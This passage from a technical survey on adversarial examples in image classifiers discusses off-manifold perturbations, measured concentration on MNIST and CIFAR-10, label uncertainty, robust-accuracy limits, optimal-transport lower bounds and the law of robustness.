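Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, has the same effect. Nothing in the data pushes the perpendicular weights back up, so T steps with step size s and decay coefficient λ multiply them by (1 − sλ)^T. With s = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, they reach the smaller scale after about 74,000 steps at n = 784 and 126,000 at n = 150,528.

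Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on three-layer networks, using data from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and MNIST reduced to its 32 leading principal directions. When they divided the first layer's starting weights by a constant, attacks needed larger perturbations, whether they were unrestricted or limited to directions perpendicular to the data. The change made almost no difference to attacks that stayed within the data's subspace, where training does change the weights.

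Real images lie only approximately in a small subspace. The leading 153 directions hold 95% of the variance in MNIST, and the leading 216 hold 95% in CIFAR-10. The remaining 5% lets training affect the weights somewhat in the other directions. If the manifold is curved, a direction perpendicular to it at one image may run along it at another, so training may change the weights in that direction too. Melamed and colleagues leave the curved case as an open problem. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel earlier observed in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) that the decision boundaries of trained networks also stay very close to the data manifold on realistic datasets.

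### Too much space around the data

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) attributes off-manifold errors to how little of the surrounding space the training data cover. To withstand every change of size b, a classifier must be right throughout a tube of radius b around the manifold. The tube has n dimensions even if the manifold has only d, and the difference n − d is called the codimension.

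Adversarial training teaches a network to be right within distance b of each training point. If the manifold has d-dimensional volume V and b is small compared with its curvature, the balls around m training points cover at most a fraction

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n-d}{2}+1\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac n2+1\right)}\cdot\frac{m\,b^d}{V}$$

of the tube, where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. For fixed m and d, this tends to zero as n grows.

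For example, balls of radius 1 around a grid of 225 training points can cover a flat square with sides of length 20. But in n = 500 dimensions, the same balls cover at most 0.7% of the tube of radius 1 around the square. Most of the tube's volume lies close to its outer edge, where a point is within 1 of a training point only if it is almost directly above that training point.

Low coverage allows errors, but whether they occur depends on how the classifier labels the uncovered space. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, labels it well. If the classes lie on two parallel planes, a change perpendicular to both planes and to the line between them adds the same amount to every squared distance, so it cannot change which training point is closest. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that for two parallel d-dimensional planes, a method that guarantees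 correct labels only in balls around the training points can need at least 2^(d/2) times as many points as nearest neighbour.

An experiment tested this on two-dimensional planes a distance of 2 apart. After adversarial training with b = 1 on 450 points, attackers could still fool the network with changes smaller than 1, and even smaller changes were enough as the codimension grew. The network trained on 6,498 points was still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier using 450.

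These results are evidence against a suggestion in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) that adversarial training should remove off-manifold attacks because the attacked images fill all n dimensions. A full-dimensional set can still be far too large for a finite training set to cover. The paper also finds that off-manifold perturbations can become arbitrarily small in ℓ∞ distance as the codimension grows, because the attacker can spread a change over more coordinates.

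Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of attacks on networks that separate two concentric circles. The table gives the share of one-step gradient attacks that were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, next to the share expected for random directions.

| Codimension | Attacks | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

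At high codimension, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the manifold, so the angles are weak evidence of what the attack exploits. At codimension 1, the perpendicular direction leads to the other circle. The stronger evidence is that ordinary networks became steadily easier to fool as the codimension grew, even though the circles stayed the same and the training points covered them densely.

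### Comparing attacks on and off the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) compared the two kinds of attack on images. For one dataset, they generated the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them, so the manifold was known exactly. They attacked the networks with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, then searched for the closest point on the manifold to each adversarial image. The closest point was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the manifold almost perpendicularly.

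They found the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold near each image by the subspace through its 50 nearest neighbours. The caution about angles also applies, since a random change to a 784-pixel image would have about 97% of its length outside a 50-dimensional subspace.

The on-manifold attacks changed the font transformations or the latent coordinates of a generator trained on one class, instead of the pixels. These attacks also succeeded, though the examples were considerably harder to find and usually required larger changes to the pixels, as Fawzi and colleagues had also reported. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. The generators were imperfect, so some of these images may lie slightly off the true manifold.

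Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew and test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed unless the network had adversarial training. Ordinary attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is large, so they might have succeeded too often for a difference to show. However, the result was the same on CelebA, a dataset of faces, when Stutz and colleagues compared the average size of the perturbations instead of success rates.

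The blow-up argument links vulnerability to the error rate η. On-manifold attacks fit this relationship, as did the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found on their spheres. But ordinary attacks do not become harder as η falls, so the nearby errors they exploit must have a source other than concentration.

Training can change the balance between the two kinds of error. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports that a model's adversarial errors resemble its ordinary mistakes much more closely after training with Gaussian noise added to the pixels. The noise gives the network examples that vary in directions in which clean images do not.

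### The inputs a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, whether or not they resemble real images. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it, they started from images of uniform random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised the class's probability, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They stopped when that probability reached 90%.

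They measured the dimension of these samples in two ways. The participation ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix. It equals n when the variance is the same in every direction and 1 when a single direction has all of it. The other is a nearest-neighbour estimate, which gives only a lower bound for sets of such high dimension.

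For a CIFAR-10 network with 95% ordinary accuracy and no robust accuracy, the images assigned to a class had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. Nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension were at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks assign exponentially many more images to a class than people do. They propose that a set this large comes close to every image, which would explain adversarial examples.

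The starting noise may account for most of the participation ratio of 3,060. Because of sampling error, a million images of pure noise in n dimensions have a ratio of n/(1 + n/10⁶), which is about 3,063 here. For images of ImageNet's size it is about 131,000, and Salvatore and colleagues report over 130,000 for a standard network on ImageNet. If the search barely changes the noise before the network becomes confident, the samples keep the dimension of the noise. Single-colour images vary in only three ways, so a search that started from them and changed them equally little would give a ratio close to 3.

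A result for CLIP, a model that matches images to text, fits this explanation. The dimension was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

### Dimension, volume and distance

A set can have a high dimension without being large or close to most images. For example, the images within 0.001 of one cat photograph form a ball with the full 3,072 dimensions, but its volume is tiny and most images are far from it. A set can also have little volume and still be close to everything, like fine dust spread through a room.

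A related problem with the comparison with people is that they also recognise cats in images that are not natural photographs. Adding faint noise to every pixel leaves the cat recognisable, and the set of all such noisy pictures has 3,072 dimensions.

Salvatore and colleagues' own model shows that size matters as well as dimension. They replace the set with a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a random position. If R is the root-mean-square of its principal radii, the average squared distance to it from a random point is approximately

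$$\frac{n-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6} - R\right)^2.$$

In their simulation, with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 at low dimensions to about 50 at full dimension. But if R is close to zero, the formula gives n/6, or 512, for every d. They chose the radii to match their estimate of the volume of a non-robust network's set, but that estimate treats the set as a filled ellipsoid, so it would miss any gaps.

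They also measured distance directly, which is the best reply to the objection. The squared distance from random noise to the point where the search stopped ranged from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets to almost zero for the highest. Searches that started from natural images of other classes covered slightly shorter distances. A better search could only shorten these distances, so the sets of non-robust networks do come close to most images. The volume of those sets has not been measured.

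Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with a lower dimension. The most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, which is 25 times that of natural images. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the horse, dog and deer sets had ratios of only 80 to 140, and samples from them were recognisable as those animals. In less robust networks, almost all samples looked like noise.

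The method probably produces some of this correlation by itself. A robust network forces the search to move further from the starting noise, and the longer path adds patterns that samples of the same class share. These patterns concentrate the variance in fewer directions, which lowers the participation ratio. Lower dimension may therefore be a consequence of robustness rather than its cause. None of the networks was trained to reduce dimension, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

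An earlier way of measuring dimension gave the opposite correlation. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched random flat slices of the input space for images of a class. They assigned a class a higher dimension if slices with fewer dimensions could reach it. Their CIFAR-10 classes also had more than 3,000 dimensions, but networks with higher-dimensional classes were more robust to random noise and other image corruptions.

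A model can resist random noise without resisting attacks, so both results can hold. The dimension measured by the slice method also depends on how wide a class region is as seen from the starting image. A wider region leaves more room for random changes around the images inside it, which could explain why a higher measured dimension went with better robustness.

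## Concentration measured on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Off-manifold errors can make a network vulnerable even if its data do not concentrate. Finding out how much of the vulnerability concentration could explain requires measuring how fast sets of real images expand. Generator-based estimates do this only for generated images. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used the datasets themselves to look for the set with probability at least η whose b-expansion has the smallest probability. That probability is the lowest adversarial risk possible for a classifier with an error rate of at least η.

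### Searching for a set that barely expands

The distribution of images is unknown, and there are too many sets to search. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore used a sample of m images in place of the distribution and searched only a family of simple sets. For ℓ∞ distance, each set is everything outside T boxes, where a box limits each pixel to a range of values. For Euclidean distance, each set is a union of T balls.

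An unrestricted search would overfit the sample in two ways. It could pick tiny balls around 5% of the sampled images. This set contains 5% of the sample, and expanding it adds no other sampled images, but new images would almost never fall in it. The search could also take an ordinary region and add isolated points, which have zero probability. If every added point is slightly more than b from every sampled image, expanding the points covers none of the sample but may cover nearly all new images.

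It must be possible to estimate the probabilities of both the sets and their expansions from a sample. This holds for balls and boxes because expanding a ball gives a larger ball, and expanding the region outside a box shrinks the box. Mahloujifar and colleagues also tried regions defined by neural networks, for which no such guarantee is known, and the results carried over poorly to new images.

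They proved that, as T grows, the smallest expansion within the family approaches the smallest expansion of any set with probability 1, provided the sample has at least T⁴ images. The theorem gives no error bound for a particular T and assumes that the search finds the best set in the family. For CIFAR-10 at b = 8/255, they used T = 40 boxes, so T⁴ is 2.56 million, but the dataset has 50,000 training images.

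The search was heuristic. For ℓ∞ distance, it took the training images with the closest neighbours, grouped them into T clusters and drew a box around each. The error region was every point more than b from all the boxes, so that expanding it by b would not reach the clusters. For Euclidean distance, the search placed the balls one at a time, each centred on a training image, and at each step chose the ball that grew least when expanded.

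They then counted the test images in the final region and in its expansion. These counts are trustworthy even without the convergence theorem, because the search used only training images. (They did use the test images to choose T, which makes the counts slightly too favourable.)

The counts can rule out a guarantee of high adversarial risk, but they can't establish one. If the search finds a region that grows from 5% to 18%, no theorem about all classifiers with 5% error can guarantee a risk above 18%, since a classifier that errs exactly on that region would be a counterexample. That doesn't mean any training method would produce such a classifier. If every region the search finds grows to 90%, the search may still have missed one that grows less.

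Prescott and colleagues demonstrated such a miss by running the box method on 30,000 samples with 784 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, using an ℓ∞ budget of 1. Every region it found with probability one half expanded to cover everything, while the true minimum probability after expansion is 84.13%.

### Results from boxes and balls

The table gives some of the results on test images, next to the success rate of attacks on robust networks of the time. Madry and colleagues trained the two networks for ℓ∞ distance, and Schott and colleagues trained the one for Euclidean distance. The networks' ordinary error rates were 1.2% and 1.0% on MNIST and 12.7% on CIFAR-10. A dash means the paper has no network to compare at that error rate and budget.

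| Dataset | Metric | b | η | Probability after expansion | Attack success on a robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 1.21% | 9.92% | – |
| MNIST | Euclidean | 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 20.00% |
| MNIST | Euclidean | 4.74 | 1.07% | 10.09% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 5.94% | 18.13% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 52.96% |
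| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 16/255 | 5.28% | 28.83% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 0.49 | 5.14% | 5.83% | – |

On CIFAR-10, concentration could account for an adversarial risk of at most 29% in a classifier with about 14% error, but attacks succeeded against the trained network 53% of the time. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the only cause of adversarial examples. On MNIST in ℓ∞ distance, the two figures were close, and they inferred that the network was near the best possible robustness. The measurement does not support that inference, because it gives only an upper limit on the risk that concentration forces. A better search later overturned the inference.

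Concentration in Euclidean distance is much weaker on CIFAR-10 than it would be for independent pixels. If every pixel were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, expanding any set of probability 5.14% by a distance of 0.49 would raise its probability to at least 34%. On CIFAR-10, there is a set of the same probability that this expansion raises to only 5.83%.

Gilmer and colleagues had earlier estimated concentration on MNIST using a region of probability 1% that lies an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. Many images could be much closer than this average. Mahloujifar and colleagues applied the same method, which cuts off the digits at one end of a single direction, and counted how many digits lay within a fixed distance b of the region. A region with 1.18% of the digits grew to 3.92% at b = 1.58 and to 23.40% at b = 4.74. Unions of balls grew to only 2.19% and 10.09% at the same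 distances. On CIFAR-10, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

### Half-spaces

For ℓ∞ distance, Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with a single half-space, which contains every image x with w · x ≤ t for some direction w and cutoff t. Expanding it by b gives another half-space,

$$w \cdot x \le t + b\,\|w\|_1,$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. Half-spaces and their expansions are therefore equally simple, and one can calculate the expansion exactly. The number of images needed for a given accuracy is of order n log n, whereas for boxes and balls it also grows with T.

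A half-space expands slowly if w · x varies a lot compared with ‖w‖₁. If w has length 1, ‖w‖₁ is 1 when all the weight is on a single pixel and √n when all pixels are weighted equally. The search starts from the principal components, the directions along which the images vary most. It raises the entries of each component to increasing powers, which shifts the weight towards the pixel with the largest entry, and keeps the best half-space it finds.

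The table compares the new estimates with those from boxes.

| Data | b (ℓ∞) | η, approximately | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussians, n = 784 | 1 | 5% | 89.75% | 26.37% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1% | 3.64% | 1.35% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.3 | 5% | 17.46% | 8.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5% | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.13% | 6.28% |
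| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.83% | 7.34% |

For the Gaussian data, the true value is 25.95%, and about 1,000 samples were enough to estimate it to within one percentage point. The true values for images are unknown, but expanding a set cannot reduce its probability. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the half-space itself contained 5.22% of the images, so no further search could lower the estimate by much more than one percentage point.

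A classifier with 5% error on CIFAR-10 could in principle withstand ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 on 93.7% of images. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important reason existing classifiers are vulnerable on these datasets.

Sets can expand slowly in ℓ∞ even when pixels are independent, so the low ℓ∞ figures are not evidence that dependence between pixels prevents concentration. The standard deviation of w · x, divided by ‖w‖₁, is at most that of the most variable pixel. CIFAR-10 pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.25. If one were Gaussian, a region that depended only on that pixel would grow from 5% to about 6.4% at b = 8/255, almost exactly the measured figure. The Euclidean results are better evidence about the images themselves.

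Half-spaces are not always the best choice, either. In Euclidean distance on MNIST, the regions found using balls grew less than half as much as the half-space along the direction of greatest variation.

### Errors that a classifier would make

A classifier that errs only when one corner pixel is very dark would be quite robust, but no training method is likely to produce it. Zhang and Evans (2021) object in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that the estimates ignore labels. Relabeling every image at random would not change the concentration function.

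They illustrate the problem with two equally likely Gaussian classes, where an input's true label is the class whose centre is closer. Among sets of a given small probability, the one that expands most slowly is a half-space on the far side of one class. All its members are far from the other class, so they should be the easiest inputs to label.

For example, let the centres be 4 standard deviations apart. If the errors are the most extreme 1% of inputs on one side, a budget of half a standard deviation raises the risk to 3.0%. A more plausible classifier, with its boundary 0.18 standard deviations from the correct place, also has 1% error, but the same budget raises its risk to 7.5%.

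To rule out implausible error regions, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

$$1 - p_{\text{assigned}} + p_{\text{other}},$$

where the first p is the share of people who chose the image's official label and the second is the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 70% call a picture a cat, 25% call it a dog and the official label is "cat", the score is 0.55. A score of 0 means that everyone agrees with the official label, and 2 means that everyone agrees on a different one.

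More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, and about 2%, or about 200 images, score above 0.7. (The paper also counts some 400 images above 1.2, which is inconsistent with that figure.) The average score is below 0.1 for all test images and between 0.17 and 0.23 for those that leading robust networks misclassified.

Zhang and Evans then repeated the search for slowly expanding regions, but accepted only regions with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. For classifiers with about 8% ordinary error and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this requirement lowered the limit on robust accuracy from about 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%. Of its 34-point shortfall from perfect accuracy, 8 points were ordinary errors, concentration could account for 2 more, and the uncertainty requirement for another 8, which left 16 points unexplained.

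The effect was much smaller at about 5% ordinary error, where the requirement lowered the limit only from 92.4% to 91.0%. Results for that setting varied by about one point between runs, so the difference could be partly noise. The effect was clearer at larger budgets, and with a Euclidean budget of 1.5, for instance, the limit fell from 91.8% to 82.9%.

The search used only 5,000 images, and a better one could raise all of these limits by finding a slower-expanding region that also meets the requirement. However, a region meets the requirement even if only 17% of its images have a score of 1 and the rest have a score of 0, so most of it can consist of images that no good classifier would get wrong. Excluding such regions could lower the limits.

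Another experiment in the paper suggests that few successful attacks involve images that people label inconsistently. Zhang and Evans let a robust network abstain on the 2% of test images with scores above 0.7, which raised its accuracy under attack only from 59.5% to 60.4%. By these figures, those images accounted for about 4% of the network's failures under attack.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

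RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, tests networks with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack and lowers a network's score if someone finds a stronger attack. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* listed 75.28% as the highest accuracy under attack for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. MeanSparse, the network with that score, has 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images, and all the models in that comparison date from 2024 or earlier. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks first a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). That network's accuracy under attack is about 74%, so the disagreement hardly affects the comparison with the limits.

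MeanSparse has an ordinary error rate of 6.4%. By the single-pixel calculation, a classifier with that error rate could reach about 92% accuracy under attack if concentration were the only obstacle. With label uncertainty included, the limit is 91% at about 5% error and 82% at about 8%, so the limit for MeanSparse is probably between 82% and 91%. The unexplained gap between the limit and MeanSparse's actual accuracy under attack is then about 17 points by the single-pixel calculation and between 7 and 16 points with label uncertainty.

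Bartoldson and colleagues propose a different limit on accuracy under attack. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and fitted a formula for the loss under attack. One term shrinks as the network grows, another shrinks as the training set grows, and a third remains however large both become. With perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their best network.

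In a small study, they also took attacked images that had fooled this network and showed them to people. They estimate that people, too, would score only about 90% on the attacked test set, because roughly 10% of the images no longer fit their original labels. In one example, the attack changed an image of a horse so much that people no longer called it a horse, but the benchmark still counts "horse" as the only correct answer.

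These invalid images affect the comparison with the concentration limits, which use the error-region definition and so allow a classifier to change its answer when the true label changes. If the network's new answer was right on all the invalid images and no other attack would have worked on them, its robustness would be about 84% rather than 74%. That could close the gap to the limits with label uncertainty, but the network would still be about 8 points below the limit from concentration alone.

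The 90% ceiling is less firm than the concentration limits. The scaling formula extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude and applies to one way of training networks, so a different method might level off at a different accuracy. Invalid images limit only classifiers that agree with people about the altered pictures. A classifier that kept the original label would score higher on the benchmark. Such a classifier could exist, because the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes are more than three times what it needs at this budget.

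Nor is 90% a measure of how robust people are, since the attacks were designed to fool the network.

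## Theorems that hold for any input distribution

MNIST and CIFAR-10 concentrate too weakly to explain why trained networks are so easy to fool. Some limits on robustness do not depend on concentration, so they apply to photographs as well as to images with independent pixels. Their conclusions differ from those of the blow-up theorem and are usually weaker.

### Matching one class to the other

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives the lowest adversarial error that any classifier can achieve on two equally common classes. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives the altered input a label other than the original input's true label, so the result also covers classifiers that make no mistakes on unaltered inputs.

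If a cat picture and a dog picture are at most 2b apart, an attacker with budget b can turn either of them into the picture halfway between, so every classifier fails on at least one of the two. Let M(b) be the largest share of the cats that one can pair with dogs in this way, using each picture only once. The least possible adversarial error is then exactly

$$\frac{M(b)}{2}.$$

Optimal transport studies how to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty for moving probability. Here a move of up to 2b has penalty 0 and a longer move has penalty 1, so the minimum total penalty for turning the cats into the dogs is 1 − M(b).

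An example with four inputs on a line shows how the matching works. The cats are at positions 0 and 4, the dogs are at 1 and 9, and each input has probability 1/4.

| b | Pairs at most 2b apart | Largest matching | Least adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | one pair | 25% |
| 2 | 0 and 1, 4 and 1 | one pair | 25% |
| 3 | 0 and 1, 4 and 1, 4 and 9 | two pairs | 50% |

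At b = 2, both cats are close to the dog at 1, but that dog can be matched with only one of them. A classifier with its boundary at 6.5 misclassifies this dog but gets the other three inputs right under every attack. At b = 3, two separate pairs are in conflict, so any classifier must fail on at least two of the four inputs, which is no better than guessing.

Such a classifier always exists because of a theorem of König. If the largest matching has k pairs, there are k inputs such that every conflicting pair includes at least one of them. If the classifier is allowed to get those k inputs wrong, every remaining cat is more than 2b from every remaining dog. It can then label everything within b of a remaining cat "cat" and everything else "dog". Bhagoji and colleagues extended this result from finite sets to general distributions.

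In 2020 Dohmatob rewrote the transport cost in terms of expansions. With P₁ and P₂ for the two class-conditional distributions and a matching distance of 2b, the least error becomes

$$\frac12\left(1 - \max_{U}\big[P_1(U) - P_2(U_{2b})\big]\right).$$

A robust classifier therefore exists if some set U contains nearly all the cats and its 2b-expansion contains almost no dogs. The blow-up theorem also expands a set, but it measures how much of the set's own distribution the expansion covers. Dohmatob's formulas match inputs within b of each other instead of 2b, so his limit is valid but can be too low. For two images 1.5b apart, one from each class, his limit is 0, although every classifier fails on at least one of them.

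### Gaussian classes and weak features

For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the least error exactly and proved that a linear classifier achieves it. If every coordinate has variance 1 and the centres are D apart, the least error under Euclidean attacks is

$$\Phi\left(b - \frac{D}{2}\right)$$

for b up to D/2. With D = 4, this is 2.3% without an attack, 15.9% at b = 1 and 50% at b = 2. The number of coordinates does not appear.

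Dohmatob also gave limits that need less information about the classes. If nearly all of each class lies within R of its centre, an attacker with b ≥ R + D/2 can move almost any cat and dog to the same point. This limit is very loose in high dimension. For the same Gaussian classes with n = 784, R is about 28, so it requires a budget of about 30, whereas the exact limit requires 2.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the best classifier depends on the attack budget b, because the attacker can erase the difference between the classes in any coordinate where their averages differ by at most 2b. Suppose each coordinate has variance 1 and the class centres are at +μ and −μ, where μ is 2 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the other 783. The most accurate classifier on unaltered inputs uses all 784 coordinates and has an error of 0.03%. With b = 0.1, an attacker can reduce the 783 weak coordinates to noise, which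 raises this classifier's error to 13%. A classifier that ignores the weak coordinates has 2.3% error without the attack and 2.9% with it. No classifier has a lower error under this attack, so robustness here requires giving up some accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### Matching images

To apply the theorem to images, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, found every pair at most 2b apart and computed the largest matching. They used classes 3 and 7 in each dataset, which are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10.

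For ℓ∞ distance, the classes were so well separated that the limits were uninformative. The gaps Yang and colleagues measured between classes lead to the same conclusion. Apart from a few exceptions such as duplicates, no images from different classes are close enough to form pairs at the usual budgets, so the least possible error on the measured images is 0 or very close to it.

In Euclidean distance, the least possible error does become positive as b grows. The researchers compared it with the error of adversarially trained networks, whose ordinary accuracy was 99.9% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% on CIFAR-10. The networks' error exceeded the theoretical minimum, and the difference grew with the budget, especially on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training stopped converging beyond b = 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet an attacker needs a much larger budget on CIFAR-10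 than on the other two to reduce every classifier to guessing. Training therefore failed earliest on the dataset with the best-separated classes, so class overlap cannot explain the failure.

The minimum measured on the sampled images tends to be lower than the minimum for the full distributions, because a sample contains only a few of the possible cats and horses and so misses many close pairs. For random static labelled by coin flips, the measured minimum can be 0 even though no classifier does better than chance on new images. Dohmatob notes that the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate can grow exponentially with the dimension.

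### Smoothness and the number of parameters

The law of robustness, which earlier came up for inputs with exponential tails, concerns how a model fits its training data. Suppose the labels are noisy, so that even the best possible prediction has an average squared error of σ². A model whose training error is clearly below σ² has memorised some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with p parameters can do this only if its Lipschitz constant L is at least of order

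$$\sqrt{\frac{mn}{p}},$$

where m is the number of training samples. They assumed isoperimetry, meaning that functions with Lipschitz constant 1 vary by only about 1/√n around their average when inputs have a typical length of 1. They also assumed that the weights are not enormous.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) dropped the isoperimetry assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. They proved a lower bound of order √(m/p) for any distribution on a ball of radius 1. The table compares the two bounds for m = 60,000 and n = 784, the size of MNIST, leaving out constants and logarithms.

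| Parameters p | With isoperimetry, √(mn/p) | Any bounded distribution, √(m/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 21.7 | 0.77 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 0.24 |
| 47 million | 1.0 | 0.036 |

If a model outputs 1 on an input and its Lipschitz constant L is 6.9, no change to the input smaller than 0.145 can make the output negative. A small L therefore guarantees robustness, but a large L shows only that the output is steep somewhere, perhaps between two training images with conflicting labels. Most test images could still be far from any steep region. The law also does not apply if training stops before the model fits the noise, as Bubeck and Sellke note.

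### Where the factor √n is lost

The proof bounds the probability that one fixed function f fits the random data. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, +1 or −1, and f must match them exactly. Since f is L-Lipschitz, the inputs where f = 1 are at least 2/L away from those where f = −1. By isoperimetry, one of these two sets has probability at most about exp(−n/L²), up to constants in the exponent. About half of the m samples have the corresponding label and must fall in that small set, so the probability that f fits all the data is at most about exp(−mn/L²), again up to constants in the exponent.

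A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) different functions, again up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. If L is much smaller than √(mn/p), each function is so unlikely to fit that, even among this many, probably none does.

Wu and colleagues do not assume that the distribution concentrates, so they can use only the fact that the inputs lie in a bounded ball. A function with Lipschitz constant L can then vary by order L, whereas isoperimetry would limit the variation to order L/√n. This removes the factor n from the exponent, so each function fits the data with probability at most about exp(−m/L²). Counting functions as before then gives a lower bound on L of order √(m/p).

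Functions can vary this much when the input distribution is the copied coin. If all n coordinates equal 1/√n on heads and −1/√n on tails, the two possible inputs are 2 apart. A function with L = 1 can therefore output 1 on heads and −1 on tails, each with probability 1/2.

The factor √n cannot be restored for every bounded distribution. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that fits any labels by placing a smooth bump at every training input. For inputs on a sphere with k coordinates, the function needs p = m(k + 1) parameters, and L stays bounded if k is at least of order log m. The same function works when that sphere lies in a space with n coordinates. √(mn/p) then equals √(n/(k + 1)), which grows without limit as n increases, while L stays bounded.

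Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also covers mixtures of isoperimetric components, so it can still hold when the data form separated clusters. Labels are noisy within each component, so the model must change its output there and not only in the gaps between components. The theorem requires many samples per component, because otherwise every possible input could be treated as its own component. For mixtures, the theorem is less fragile than the blow-up theorem, whose conclusion can fail for a mixture of only ten Gaussians.

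### How much the bounds guarantee

The constants matter at realistic sizes. Bubeck and Sellke's formal theorem contains a factor of 1/512, and Wu and colleagues' contains 1/32. For a million parameters, these factors reduce the first bound from 6.9 to 0.013 and the second from 0.24 to 0.008, even before accounting for the logarithms.

A direct count gives a better bound. Suppose a network with 8-bit weights must fit coin-flip labels on 60,000 Gaussian inputs, each with 784 coordinates of variance 1/784. With 100,000 weights, the network has 2^800,000 possible settings, and the argument above shows that any setting that fits all the labels almost certainly has L of at least 5.0. With a million weights, the bound drops to 1.5. But some inputs with opposite labels are only about 1.2 apart, which already requires L to be at least 1.6 for a network of any size. The parameter count therefore strengthens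 the bound only for the smaller network.

A more basic limitation of the distribution-free bound is that it can never guarantee more than about L ≥ 1. Peter (2026) proved that fitting noisy labels requires a minimum number of parameters, however steep the model is. If ε is the margin by which the training error falls below σ², then the number of parameters p times a logarithm must exceed about mε²/1,024. Substituting this into Wu and colleagues' bound gives the limit. Any model that outputs both 1 and −1 within a ball of radius 1 already has L ≥ 1, so although the theorem holds for photographs, it gives little reason to expect a network trained on them to be fragile.

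Wu and colleagues also proved that a model of any size can fit noisy labels only if L is at least of order m^(1/n), because when a ball contains enough samples, some must lie close together. For MNIST, 60,000^(1/784) is 1.01, so this crowding is negligible if all 784 dimensions count. If the digits have only 7 to 13 intrinsic dimensions, as Pope and colleagues estimated, the value is 4.8 for 7 dimensions and 2.3 for 13, again without constants.

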